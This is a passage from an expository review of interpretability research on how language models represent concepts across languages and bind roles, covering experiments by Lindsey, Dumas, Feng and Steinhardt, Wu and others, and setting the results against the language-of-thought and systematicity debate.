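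Wu and colleagues did try a reversal, using whole activations for English sentences and their logical formulas. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the formula names Eleanor as the seller and Evelyn as the recipient. They swapped the two names in the formula, which kept the same words but no longer matched the sentence. Over 2,233 such sentences, activations were generally closer to the correct formula than to the swapped one, although BLOOM did little better than chance. The better models' activations must therefore contain some information about who did what. The comparison does not show what form this information takes or whether the models use it. Only interventions on the roles themselves can settle those questions.

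## Intervention experiments: swapping concepts between languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. The French version was *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is"), and Claude completed it with "grand". To test whether the same features produced the answer in each language, they took features from one prompt and put them into the others.

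### From a prompt to a graph

The researchers first had to identify which features mattered for these prompts. They used a replacement model, a copy of Claude in which the features of the cross-layer transcoder replace the MLP neurons. The copy is imperfect, so for each prompt they measured how far it departed from the original and added the difference back as "error nodes", corrections that nobody can interpret. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the replacement model in detail.

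Because the attention weights come from Claude's own run and stay fixed, the contributions that features make to one another add up. Suppose a feature for smallness has strength 3, and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the input of a feature for largeness. It then contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If a feature for opposites contributes 2 and another feature contributes −1, the total input is 2.5, and researchers can tell how much of it came from each source. An attribution graph diagrams these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and each line shows how much one feature contributes to another.

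A full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. For example, in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) kept only the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the model's final scores. After pruning their own graphs, Lindsey and colleagues sorted the remaining features by hand into groups with related meanings.

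Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by suppressing or activating groups of features in Claude itself. They chose the groups and labels before measuring, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

### Three parts of one answer

The graphs for the three languages were very similar. Features for size became active on the word for "small". At the end of the prompt, where Claude had to produce the next word, other features responded to the request for an opposite. Together, these two groups activated features for largeness. A separate group tracked the language and determined which word for "large" Claude produced. It included features that respond to an opening quotation mark in French or Chinese text.

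Lindsey and colleagues call the three parts the operation (antonym), the operand (small, the word the operation applies to) and the language. They swapped each part separately by suppressing its features and activating substitutes.

| Part | Where its features are active | Substitute | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, at the end of the prompt | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
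| Operand | Early layers, on "small", "petit" or 小 | Heat features from an English prompt about "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | First few layers, at the end of the prompt | Features that detect another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

The second swap is the easiest to interpret. The French prompt did not mention heat, and the heat features came from an English sentence, yet Claude answered with a French word for the opposite of "hot". If Claude had separate concepts of temperature for English and French, the English features should have had no useful effect in the French prompt, or should have produced an English word. The swap also changed the concept while leaving the request for an opposite intact.

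The first swap worked less smoothly. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their strength in the synonym prompt, since the answer didn't change until the features reached about four times their original strength. This threshold was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if the languages share a mechanism. But such strengths are unnatural, so the swap is better evidence of what the features can make Claude do than of what they normally do.

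One possible reason is that synonym features fit poorly into a computation about antonyms. Lindsey and colleagues saw something similar when they asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing the Texas features with California features made Claude answer "Sacramento". The replacement features needed extra strength only when they represented places that are not American states.

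The languages also share less of the mechanism than the simplified diagrams suggest. Of the 27 features in the groups labeled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active in French and Chinese but influence the answer in only one of them. Pruning probably exaggerates the difference, because a feature that falls just below the cut-off in one language counts as missing. Even so, the three prompts relied on partly different subsets of a common set of features.

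### Where small becomes large

The graphs also omit the step that turns "small" into "large". Lindsey and colleagues could see that the antonym features mattered, but these features worked by changing which earlier words Claude's attention drew on, and the method does not explain that change.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method and returned to the French prompt. A transformer's attention component consists of many heads, which each compute their own attention weights. To decide how much the end of the prompt should draw on the word "petit", a head computes a score from the vectors at the two positions. If the vector at the end is the sum of features a and b, the vector at "petit" is the sum of c and d, and W is the head's matrix, the score is

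(a + b) · W(c + d) = a · Wc + a · Wd + b · Wc + b · Wd

Each term belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that contribute most. A limited set of heads carried information from "small" to "large". Features for "opposite" at the end of the prompt and features marking "petit" as an adjective both contributed to these heads' scores. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in these heads, Claude became much less likely to write a French word for "large" and favoured "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

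The heads seem to perform the inversion themselves. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports heads in models of several sizes and designs that map "hot" to "cold", "true" to "false" and "north" to "south". Such a head applies one operation to many words, which is closer to a reusable rule than to a list of memorised pairs. The operation is fully shared between languages only if the same heads perform it in English, French and Chinese, which is a further question.

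### What the graphs can distort

The cases Lindsey and colleagues published come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which their method succeeded. The antonym experiment therefore shows that Claude can work this way, but not how often it does.

Others have since applied the method to open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, report that this work reproduced many of the original findings. They include a graph of the French antonym prompt in a small Gemma model. They also warn that a graph records a single run. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Systematicity concerns the general case, so a graph for one sentence cannot establish it.

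Their other warning, which applies to any argument that features are symbols, is that a tool that describes everything as a sum of a few features can make a smooth process look like a collection of discrete parts. For example, some researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of digits. The separate features for "small" and "hot" could also be partly a product of the tool.

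The tool can also misrepresent the order of steps. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test on a toy model whose logic was known in advance. The transcoder reproduced the model's behavior but replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations. The penalty that keeps few features active encouraged this. Interventions only partly guard against such errors, because a successful swap shows that the features affect Claude's answer, but not that every line in the graph is correct.

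### Models trained without English

Harrasse and colleagues tested whether shared features depend on English. They trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and another model on the four other languages alone. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. If p₁ to p₅ are the proportions of its activity in the five languages, the score is

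−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. A feature with half its activity in English and half in German scores about 0.43.

Whatever the proportion of English in the training data, average scores rose towards the middle layers and then fell, as feature overlap does in Claude. The model trained without English followed the same pattern and peaked in layers 5 and 6. Harrasse and colleagues show that training on several languages can produce a shared space even if none of them is English. They call this space an architectural property, which goes a little too far, since an untrained transformer has no concepts to share and their four-layer models did not show the rise and fall.

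They could also change the output language by suppressing a few frequently active features in the last layers and activating those of another language. Lindsey and colleagues had instead swapped features in Claude's first few layers, some of them tied to quotation marks. In the small models, similar early-layer features appeared for prompts like *The opposite of "men" is "* but not consistently for other sentences. The language swap in Claude may therefore be partly due to the form of the prompt.

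### An Italian lemon

Researchers can separate concepts from languages without identifying any features. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another, as Qian and Scherrer did with Gemma-3. In their illustration, Llama 2 has to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in one prompt and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in another. They copied the activation at the end of the book prompt into the same layer of the lemon prompt, and tried this for each of the model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

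In one experiment, researchers copied an activation from a prompt asking for the Italian word for "book" into a prompt asking for the Chinese word for "lemon". When they copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". From layer 17 onwards, it gave "libro", the Italian word for "book". At layers 12 to 16, it answered "limone", the Italian word for "lemon", because the copied activation contained the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The same pattern held on average over 200 pairs of prompts.

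Models do not always determine the output language before the content. Qian and Scherrer found that Gemma-3 determined which language other than English to use only after the content, and Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual recall in which the content also came first. For the question of neutrality, it matters only that language and content can vary independently.

"Limone" has another possible explanation. The model might have a French concept of a lemon and a separate procedure for turning French concepts into Italian words. To test this, Dumas and colleagues took five prompts about the same concept, with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and averaged the activations at that word. They then put the average into a prompt that asked for a translation from French to Chinese, in place of the activation for the French word. If each activation is the sum of a shared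 concept c and a part ℓ that depends on the language, the average is

c + (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ + ℓ₄ + ℓ₅) / 5

and the concept survives intact. If the five languages had unrelated vectors, the average would resemble none of them closely. For five vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, its cosine similarity to each is only 1/√5, or about 0.45.

Averaging activations across languages made the model more likely to produce the right Chinese word than using an activation from a single language. Five other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, showed the same improvement. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not help, so the gain came from mixing languages. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. The German word "Hahn", for example, can mean a cockerel or a tap, but Spanish and Russian use different words for the two, so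 an average would favour the meaning that all the languages share.

They also put averaged activations into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition. The model's definitions were about as close to real dictionary entries as those it wrote when given the word itself, or closer. This worked even when the activations came from translation prompts, so the same representation can be used for two tasks.

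The 200 words in the definition test were all easy to picture, like "apple" and "ant". Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. They also acknowledge that language and concept may be entangled in subtler ways. The averaging test would miss such entanglement if the part shared between languages were enough to identify a concept like "lemon".

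### Plurals and the past tense

Grammatical concepts are abstract, and languages differ in which ones they mark. Brinkmann and colleagues looked for them in Llama-3 and Aya-23, both with 8 billion parameters, using sentences in 23 languages. For each concept and language, they trained a classifier to detect the concept from the model's activations, then listed the 32 features that most affected the classifier. Lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

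A few highly multilingual features caused most of the drop in accuracy. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of the shared features lowered the Llama classifiers' average accuracy to 64%, almost as far as removing all of them (61%).

Because a classifier is not part of the model, Brinkmann and colleagues also tested whether the features change what the model writes. They had Llama translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they held one multilingual feature at a chosen strength. Changing this one feature often turned a present-tense translation into the past tense, or a singular into a plural, and rarely altered the other grammatical properties they checked.

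For some concepts, one feature was not enough. The researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language, usually to a level higher than the model produces by itself, and some translations turned into nonsense. Some features with a large effect on a classifier had much less effect on the model's writing, so a model may use partly different features to recognise a plural and to produce one.

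The features for different grammatical properties also overlap. The sets for two different properties overlapped by 13.9% on average, and those for "masculine" and "singular" by 40.6%. This may reflect the languages themselves, since a French word like "il" ("he") marks both properties. The overlap still makes these features less like the words of a sentence, where one can replace "he" without changing any other word.

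### Exchanging values in mathematics problems

The experiments with Claude and Llama used short prompts designed for the purpose. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) studied longer reasoning and asked whether a feature's value in one language can replace its value in another without disturbing the output. They call this functional interchangeability.

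Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solved 250 school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Bogdanov and Huang kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages, between 60 and 202 per model. They trained a sparse autoencoder at each of the chosen layers, which described every activation using at most 128 features. The test then went as follows:

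1. Replay the model's solutions to the same problem in two languages, say German and English, and record an activation from each, at the same layer and the same distance from the end of the reasoning.
2. Use the autoencoder to turn both activations into lists of features with strengths.
3. Find the features that are active in both lists.
4. In the German list, replace the strengths of these features with the English ones and leave the rest alone.
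5. Turn the edited list back into an activation, and add whatever the autoencoder had failed to capture of the German original.
6. Put the result into the German run, let the later layers finish, and compare the model's predictions at the end of the reasoning with those from the unedited run.

Suppose the German list is {A: 2.0, B: 1.0, C: 0.5} and the English list is {A: 1.6, B: 1.2, D: 0.9}. The shared features, A and B, take their English values, so the edited German list is {A: 1.6, B: 1.2, C: 0.5}. If A and B have the same function in both languages, the edit should hardly matter.

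Bogdanov and Huang measured the disruption with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical. If the probabilities of two possible next words change from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23. They divided the divergence by the number of features exchanged, because swapping more features usually causes more disruption.

They then trained a second autoencoder for each layer, with an added objective that rewarded it for using similar features to describe activations from the same problem in different languages. This made the languages' features look more alike. If similarity were a good guide to function, the features should also have become more interchangeable. The first two columns of results below are for the ordinary autoencoder, and each range covers all the layers tested.

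| Model | Active features in common | Swaps that changed the most likely next token | Layers where the second autoencoder made features more interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (3B) | 4–6% | 9–18% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 1–17% | 5–13% | 7 of 20 |
| Qwen3 (1.7B) | 11–62% | 17–36% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 13–51% | 13–38% | 14 of 14 |
| Gemma-3 (4B) | 87–96% | 18–63% | 0 of 16 |

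Llama shared only about five to eight of its 128 features between two languages, while Gemma shared well over 100. Even so, Gemma's features were not especially interchangeable. Swapping them changed the prediction more often than swapping Llama's, as expected when so many features change at once. But the disruption per feature was also slightly greater in the layers with the most sharing, nearly all of them Gemma's, than in the layers with the least (0.0138 against 0.0124).

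Much of Gemma's feature sharing may have little to do with the content of the problems. As a control, Bogdanov and Huang took the replacement strengths from a different problem. In the Gemma layer they checked, this caused slightly less disruption than using strengths from the same problem (0.0081 against 0.0088 per feature). About 90% of Gemma's features were shared whether or not the problems matched. In most other cases, strengths from the same problem caused less disruption, so they contained some information about that problem.

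The second autoencoder increased geometric similarity almost everywhere. The similarity measure, centered kernel alignment, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when activations that are close together in one language are also close together in another. It rose by 0.25 to 0.41 in Gemma, yet the features became less interchangeable at every layer. In Llama it rose by as much as 0.67, but the features became more interchangeable at only 7 of 17 layers. Across all five models, the features became more interchangeable at half of the layers (39 of 78).

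Bogdanov and Huang suggest that the second autoencoder helps when languages already share between 15% and 60% of their features. It succeeded at 20 of the 24 layers in this range. But all 20 successes were in Qwen models and all four failures were in Phi, so something specific to Qwen could equally explain the results.

The disruption does not prove that the models reason separately in each language. A model wrote its German and English solutions independently, so 50 tokens before the end it might be multiplying in one and checking the result in the other. Swapping values would then disturb the output even if both languages used the same concepts. The features shared most consistently across languages were also not about arithmetic. Most responded to the full stop after an answer, as in "should be 29.", or to the verb that introduces it, such as "is" or "ist". Even when such features are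 perfectly multilingual, they can be weak evidence of how the model reasons.

### Opposite, small and French

These experiments provide better evidence for abstract content than for any other mark of a language of thought. Claude's heat features and Llama's averaged concepts produce the right word in languages they did not come from, which a feature tied to spelling could not do. The results from the mathematics problems limit this conclusion, because a feature active in two languages may function differently in each.

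There is also some evidence of discrete constituents, since researchers could replace "small" with "hot" without changing the operation or the language. The evidence is weaker for grammar, where features overlap, and the intervention strengths that some swaps required make it uncertain how separate the parts are in normal use. Llama also wrote definitions from translation activations, which is a modest sign of inferential promiscuity because one representation was used for two tasks, though neither task required a chain of inference.

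An operation for finding opposites works on words rather than whole thoughts, unlike a logical operator such as negation. It turns "small" into "large", which differs from "not small" because a medium-sized thing is neither small nor large.

The swaps provide almost no evidence about the two remaining marks, role-filler independence and predicate-argument structure. Claude could pass every antonym test with an unordered set of active features, such as {opposite, small, French}, because each feature fits only one role. "Small", for example, could not be the output language. "John loves Mary" is a harder test because John and Mary each fit either role, so an unordered set would not specify who loves whom.

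## Intervention experiments: how models record who did what to whom

The missing-roles problem is that a list of features for dogs, men and biting is the same for "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", no matter how many languages share those features.

A transformer has more to work with than a list, because it keeps a separate vector for each token. But word order alone doesn't show who bit whom, since "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" put the dog and the man in opposite orders but give them the same roles. The model has to combine order with grammar. It could then keep the information about each word at its own token and use attention to find the biter whenever a later word depends on it. It could also add a direction that means "biter" to the vector at "dog", or combine the whole event into one vector, as Smolensky's tensor products do.

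Feature counts and Claude's attribution graphs would miss much of this structure, because the counts ignore positions and the graphs take attention as given.

### The lawyer and the author

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, looked for roles in four models from 2018 to 2023 that had learned only to predict words: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive version that kept the roles ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a version with the same grammar but reversed roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). For each sentence they took the vector at the final full stop or, in BERT, at a marker that stands for the whole sentence. In all four models, the original sentence's vector was closer to that of the reversed version than to that of the passive version.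 People who rated the same sentences judged the passive version to be more similar to the original than the reversed version was.

Comparing whole vectors could miss the roles if they take up only a small part of each vector. Denning and colleagues therefore wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 constructions that ranged from "The man gave the woman the milk" to more convoluted passives. They subtracted one sentence's vector from another's and trained a linear classifier to tell from the difference whether both sentences had the same giver. The classifier's accuracy was mostly below 60% on constructions it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

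These low scores are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose one number in the vector is +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's number from the other's gives 0 if the giver is the same, and +2 or −2, equally often, if the givers differ. A linear classifier can apply only one cut-off to this difference, so it would get at most 75% of the pairs right even though the vector records the giver perfectly.

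Attention gave a clearer result. A classifier that used the weights of one attention head in BERT got 79% right. In this head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient in most constructions, whether active or passive. Denning and colleagues did not test the effect of changing the head's attention, so the finding does not show that BERT uses this information.

### Alice in Paris, Bob in Bangkok

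Interventions can show whether a model uses what it stores. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA two facts, such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", and asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model labels each pair with a binding ID, a vector that it adds to the activations of both members:

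- at "Alice": Alice + e₁
- at "France": France + a₁
- at "Bob": Bob + e₂
- at "Thailand": Thailand + a₂

The vectors e₁ and a₁ form the first ID, and e₂ and a₂ form the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches Bob's.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference a₂ − a₁ by averaging over 500 samples. They added it at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand". This should swap the countries' IDs without changing the countries themselves, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the original text.

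| Intervention | Questions about Alice | Questions about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size, for both | 97% | 100% |

Exchanging both sets of IDs restores the original pairs, so accuracy recovers. The random vectors show that adding something to the model's activations is not enough to make it break down.

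Addition works here because LLaMA keeps each sum at its own token. The separate positions distinguish the pairings, as multiplication does in Smolensky's scheme. Adding John, Mary and their roles into one vector gives the same total whoever loves whom. Similarly, if LLaMA added all four sums together, the total would be the same whichever country went with Alice.

The IDs also carried over between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with ones estimated from other kinds of text. Accuracy was 80% with IDs from a task about fruits and 71% with IDs from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 88% for IDs from the original task and 33% for guessing. IDs from a task with longer descriptions of people gave only 47%. These interventions worked better in larger models. One question-answering task, however, relied on a different mechanism,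 which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

A binding ID is more reusable than a feature such as "John-subject", because the same ID works with any name. But it marks only which things belong together, not the role each one plays. This makes no difference in the capitals task, since people live in countries and not the reverse. But if John and Mary simply shared an ID in "John loves Mary", they would also share it in "Mary loves John". Binding IDs therefore address the confusion that arises with two relations, where a list of features cannot show whether John loves Mary or Sally, but they do not explain how a model distinguishes the person who loves from the person who is loved.

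### Ale, jam, pie and tea

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) later found, in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, that part of a model's activations records the order in which people and things appear in the text, whether or not the text connects them. Changing this part changes which ones the model treats as belonging together. The first ID may therefore mean little more than "first in the list". This is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the activations to other positions made almost no difference, because an order number already written into an activation would have moved with it.

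A list number works well for two people but less well for twenty. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) separated three ways a model might find an answer. In their illustration, the first prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The second prompt states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at a layer just before the model looks up its answer. The model's answer then depends on what the copied activation contains.

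| Content of the copied activation | Name of the mechanism | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "The second clause" | Positional | Jam |
| "Ann" | Lexical | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | Reflexive | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | None | Tea |

With 20 clauses, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 relied almost entirely on position for the first and last clauses. When the copied activation pointed to the middle of the list, position determined only about 20% of its answers, and many others came from nearby clauses. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more precise and normally make up for this weakness. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

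The reflexive mechanism is needed because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not yet reached "tea", so the vector at "Tim" cannot record what Tim loves. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model must first get a pointer to Tim from later in the text. To check that this was a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the first prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation from before the lookup, but it did when they copied the activation one layer later, after the lookup.

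A formula combining the three mechanisms predicted Gemma's probabilities for the possible answers with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using only position scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely (0.50). A computer program that stored each drink under a person's name would find the tenth drink the same way as the first. But these models keep several imperfect records of the same fact, and which one they use depends on where the fact is in the list.

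However, people and drinks are as easy to tell apart as people and countries, so this experiment also doesn't address the question of who loves whom. Two studies of small networks address it more directly.

### A network that follows variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on short computer programs. A simple program might say k = 2, j = k and w = j, then ask for the value of w. The model has to trace w to j, j to k, and k to 2. The real programs had 17 lines, with chains of up to four steps and other assignments that didn't affect the answer. Any letter can stand on either side of the equals sign, and "w = j" does something different from "j = w", so an unordered list of letters would not help the model find the answer.

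At first the model learned only that the answer is a number, and got about 12% of the programs right. It then learned a shortcut, guessing the numbers on the first or second line, which raised accuracy to 56% because the way the researchers generated the programs often put the answer there. After many more training steps, accuracy rose to over 99.9% on programs the model had not seen.

To find out how the final model worked, Wu and colleagues ran each program alongside a copy with a different starting number, and moved activations from the copy into the original. If the model then gave the copy's answer, the moved activations carried the number. On programs that the shortcut could not solve, they could follow the number through the layers as it moved from one line of the chain to the next. One attention head in layer 8 took part in two different steps, which suggests that the model reuses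 the same operation instead of having a separate one for each step.

Wu and colleagues also found that the model stores variable names and numbers in different parts of its activations, with 26 dimensions for the names and 10 for the numbers. Swapping only the number part between two programs had the intended effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part, 87%. This is strong evidence for discrete constituents, since the researchers could change the number without changing the name.

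The model kept using its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, an early layer still moved the number straight to the end of the program, and the model used the general mechanism only when the shortcut would have failed. The test scores alone gave no reason to suspect that the model used two methods. The test programs also came from the same generator as the training programs, so the scores do not show whether the model could follow a chain of five or six steps. In the four-step programs, the researchers could trace the number only partway along the chain.

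### Matching positions

A second small network learned to apply rules from examples, much as Lake and Baroni's did with coloured circles. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, trained it on 10,000 miniature languages, and it answered 98% of the questions correctly on 2,000 more. A question might look like this:

- A = red
- B = blue
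- A S B = blue red
- B S A = ?

"S" swaps the two colours, so the answer is "red blue". The network finds it by matching positions. In the worked example, "A S B", the first colour of the answer is blue, which belongs to the third symbol, B. The third symbol in the question is A, so the network writes "red" first. The second colour in the example belongs to the first symbol, and the first symbol in the question is B, so the network then writes "blue".

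Tang and colleagues traced this procedure to particular attention heads. Some heads label each colour with the position of its symbol in the question, and others label each part of the worked example with the position it came from. A final head attends to a colour whose label matches. When Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for A and B, this head's attention shifted from red to blue, as their account predicts.

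The labels mark a position as "first" or "third" whatever symbol occupies it, so the procedure separates roles from fillers. It also distinguishes "A S B" from "B S A". But the intervention did not fully control which colours the network wrote, because other heads do similar work. Some of the rules in the test could also have appeared in training, though never together with the same colour assignments. Woydt and colleagues found the same weakness in Lake and Baroni's validation. No answer in training was longer than five colours, and the 98% accuracy does not show that the procedure works for longer answers.

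### From Dallas to Austin, and 36 plus 59

Both networks learned a single artificial task. Two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku show how a commercial model combines information without being trained for the experiment.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for saying a capital. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" did the reverse. Identifying the state and preparing to say a capital are therefore largely separate, which explains why Claude answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland. The step from a state to its capital thus worked on a state that the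 Dallas prompt did not mention. Claude also had a shortcut to "Austin" that ran alongside the two-step inference, as the small network did with its programs.

Claude added 36 and 59 in a less orderly way. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another set used only the last digits, and its feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 indicated that the sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

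The arithmetic tricks are surprisingly general, which makes them less different from the chain of inference in the other example than they first appear. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation started at minute 6 and Claude had to predict when it would end, and in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to supply the year, 1995. Replacing it with a feature for two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. A lookup table used in arithmetic, astronomy and bibliography is more than a routine for one task, though its entries might still be partly a product of the tool used to identify them.

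However, neither example requires much structure. An unordered set containing Texas and a request for a capital is enough to produce "Austin". Addition gives the same result in either order, and the feature for 6 and 9 responds to both orders. Subtraction would be a harder test, because 59 − 36 and 36 − 59 have different answers.

Lindsey and colleagues examined one problem where the grouping matters, (4 + 5) × 3. Moving the brackets to give 4 + (5 × 3) changes the answer from 27 to 19. Claude correctly answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards saying "9", while other features represented that another step remained and passed the 9 on to the multiplication. Claude used the value of 4 + 5 without giving it as the answer, as it should with part of a larger expression. A graph of one problem cannot show whether the same features would group the numbers correctly if the brackets were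 moved.

### Sentence puzzles in six languages

The binding experiments used English sentences or artificial symbols, so they do not show whether a model binds words the same way in every language. One could test this by estimating the difference between the first and second binding IDs from French prompts and adding it to the activations for English prompts. If the model then swapped Alice's and Bob's cities in its answers, the two languages would share at least this part of the mechanism.

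*Blackbird Language Matrices* (Merlo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests sentence structure in several languages with puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, the intelligence test in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern. Here the pattern consists of sentences. One puzzle begins with "The computer with the program is broken" and "The computers with the program are broken". Over seven sentences, the nouns alternate between singular and plural in a regular way, and a second phrase, "of the experiment", appears. The eighth sentence should be "The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken".

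The wrong answers show what kind of mistake a system makes. "The computers with the programs of the experiments is broken" is ungrammatical because the verb does not agree with "computers". "The computers with the program of the experiment are broken" is grammatical but breaks the pattern. A system that matched the verb to the nearest noun would make agreement mistakes.

Other puzzles require a solver to notice that roles stay the same when grammatical positions change. In "The truck was loaded with hay" and "The hay was loaded on the truck", truck and hay swap positions, but the hay ends up on the truck in both. These puzzles exist only in English. A related set uses verbs like "melt", whose subject can be the person who melts the butter or the butter itself, and includes Italian, Turkish and Hebrew versions. The agreement puzzles cover English, French, Italian and Romanian, but they test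 whether a verb matches its subject in number, which a system could get right without knowing who did what.

Merlo and colleagues report that simple networks, given language models' representations of the sentences, solve the puzzles well in more than one language by detecting systematic patterns across sentences. The representations must therefore contain information about phrases and their grammatical properties. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, hold that an activation represents something only if it carries information about it and the system uses that information. The puzzle results are evidence that the first condition is met. They do not show that the language model itself uses the information when it writes, because a separate network solves the puzzles.

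### Pointers, rules and shortcuts

The binding experiments weaken Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that only the sum of the constituents occurs in a network, not the constituents themselves. In LLaMA's representation of where Alice lives, the vectors for Alice and France occur at separate positions, and a label called a binding ID connects them. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed a classical computer to store the parts of an expression far apart, so they could not reject binding IDs merely because the parts are not side by side.

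It is harder to say whether the models apply rules to these parts in the way a classical machine does. The two small networks come closest to doing so. The same procedure works for any letter or colour, it distinguishes an expression from its reversal, and interventions show that the structure affects what the networks do. But their designers gave them tasks that are almost impossible to solve without such a procedure. Understanding natural text needs one less often, because a reader who knows something about dogs and men can usually guess who bit whom.

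Large models appear to rely on several methods at once. Gemma combines three retrieval mechanisms, and Claude uses a shortcut alongside its inference about Texas. A defender of classical theory could call this an untidy implementation of symbols, with a general rule for the cases the shortcuts miss, but none of Gemma's three mechanisms is a good candidate for that rule. Retrieval by position is unreliable in the middle of a long list, and how much the model uses the other two mechanisms depends on which part of the clause it has to retrieve. Millière and Buckner conclude that transformers can learn systematic computations over vectors with compositional structure, and that whether this amounts to a classical architecture is still debated.

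The mechanisms are better described as reusable procedures with a limited range than as task-specific routines or general rules, and some of them function as symbols within that range. Binding IDs work in texts about both capitals and fruits, and an addition feature also helps to date a journal. But IDs estimated from longer descriptions worked poorly in the capitals task, and nobody has shown that the small networks' procedures extend beyond the lengths they were trained on.

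For large models, the evidence about pairing is much better than the evidence about roles. A stronger experiment would use sentences such as "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", in which any of the four people could fill any role. Researchers would swap only whatever marks John as the lover and Mary as the beloved, then check whether the model reports that Mary loves John, draws the right conclusions from that, and still reports that Bill hates Sally.

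## Three readings: support, refutation, or a different question

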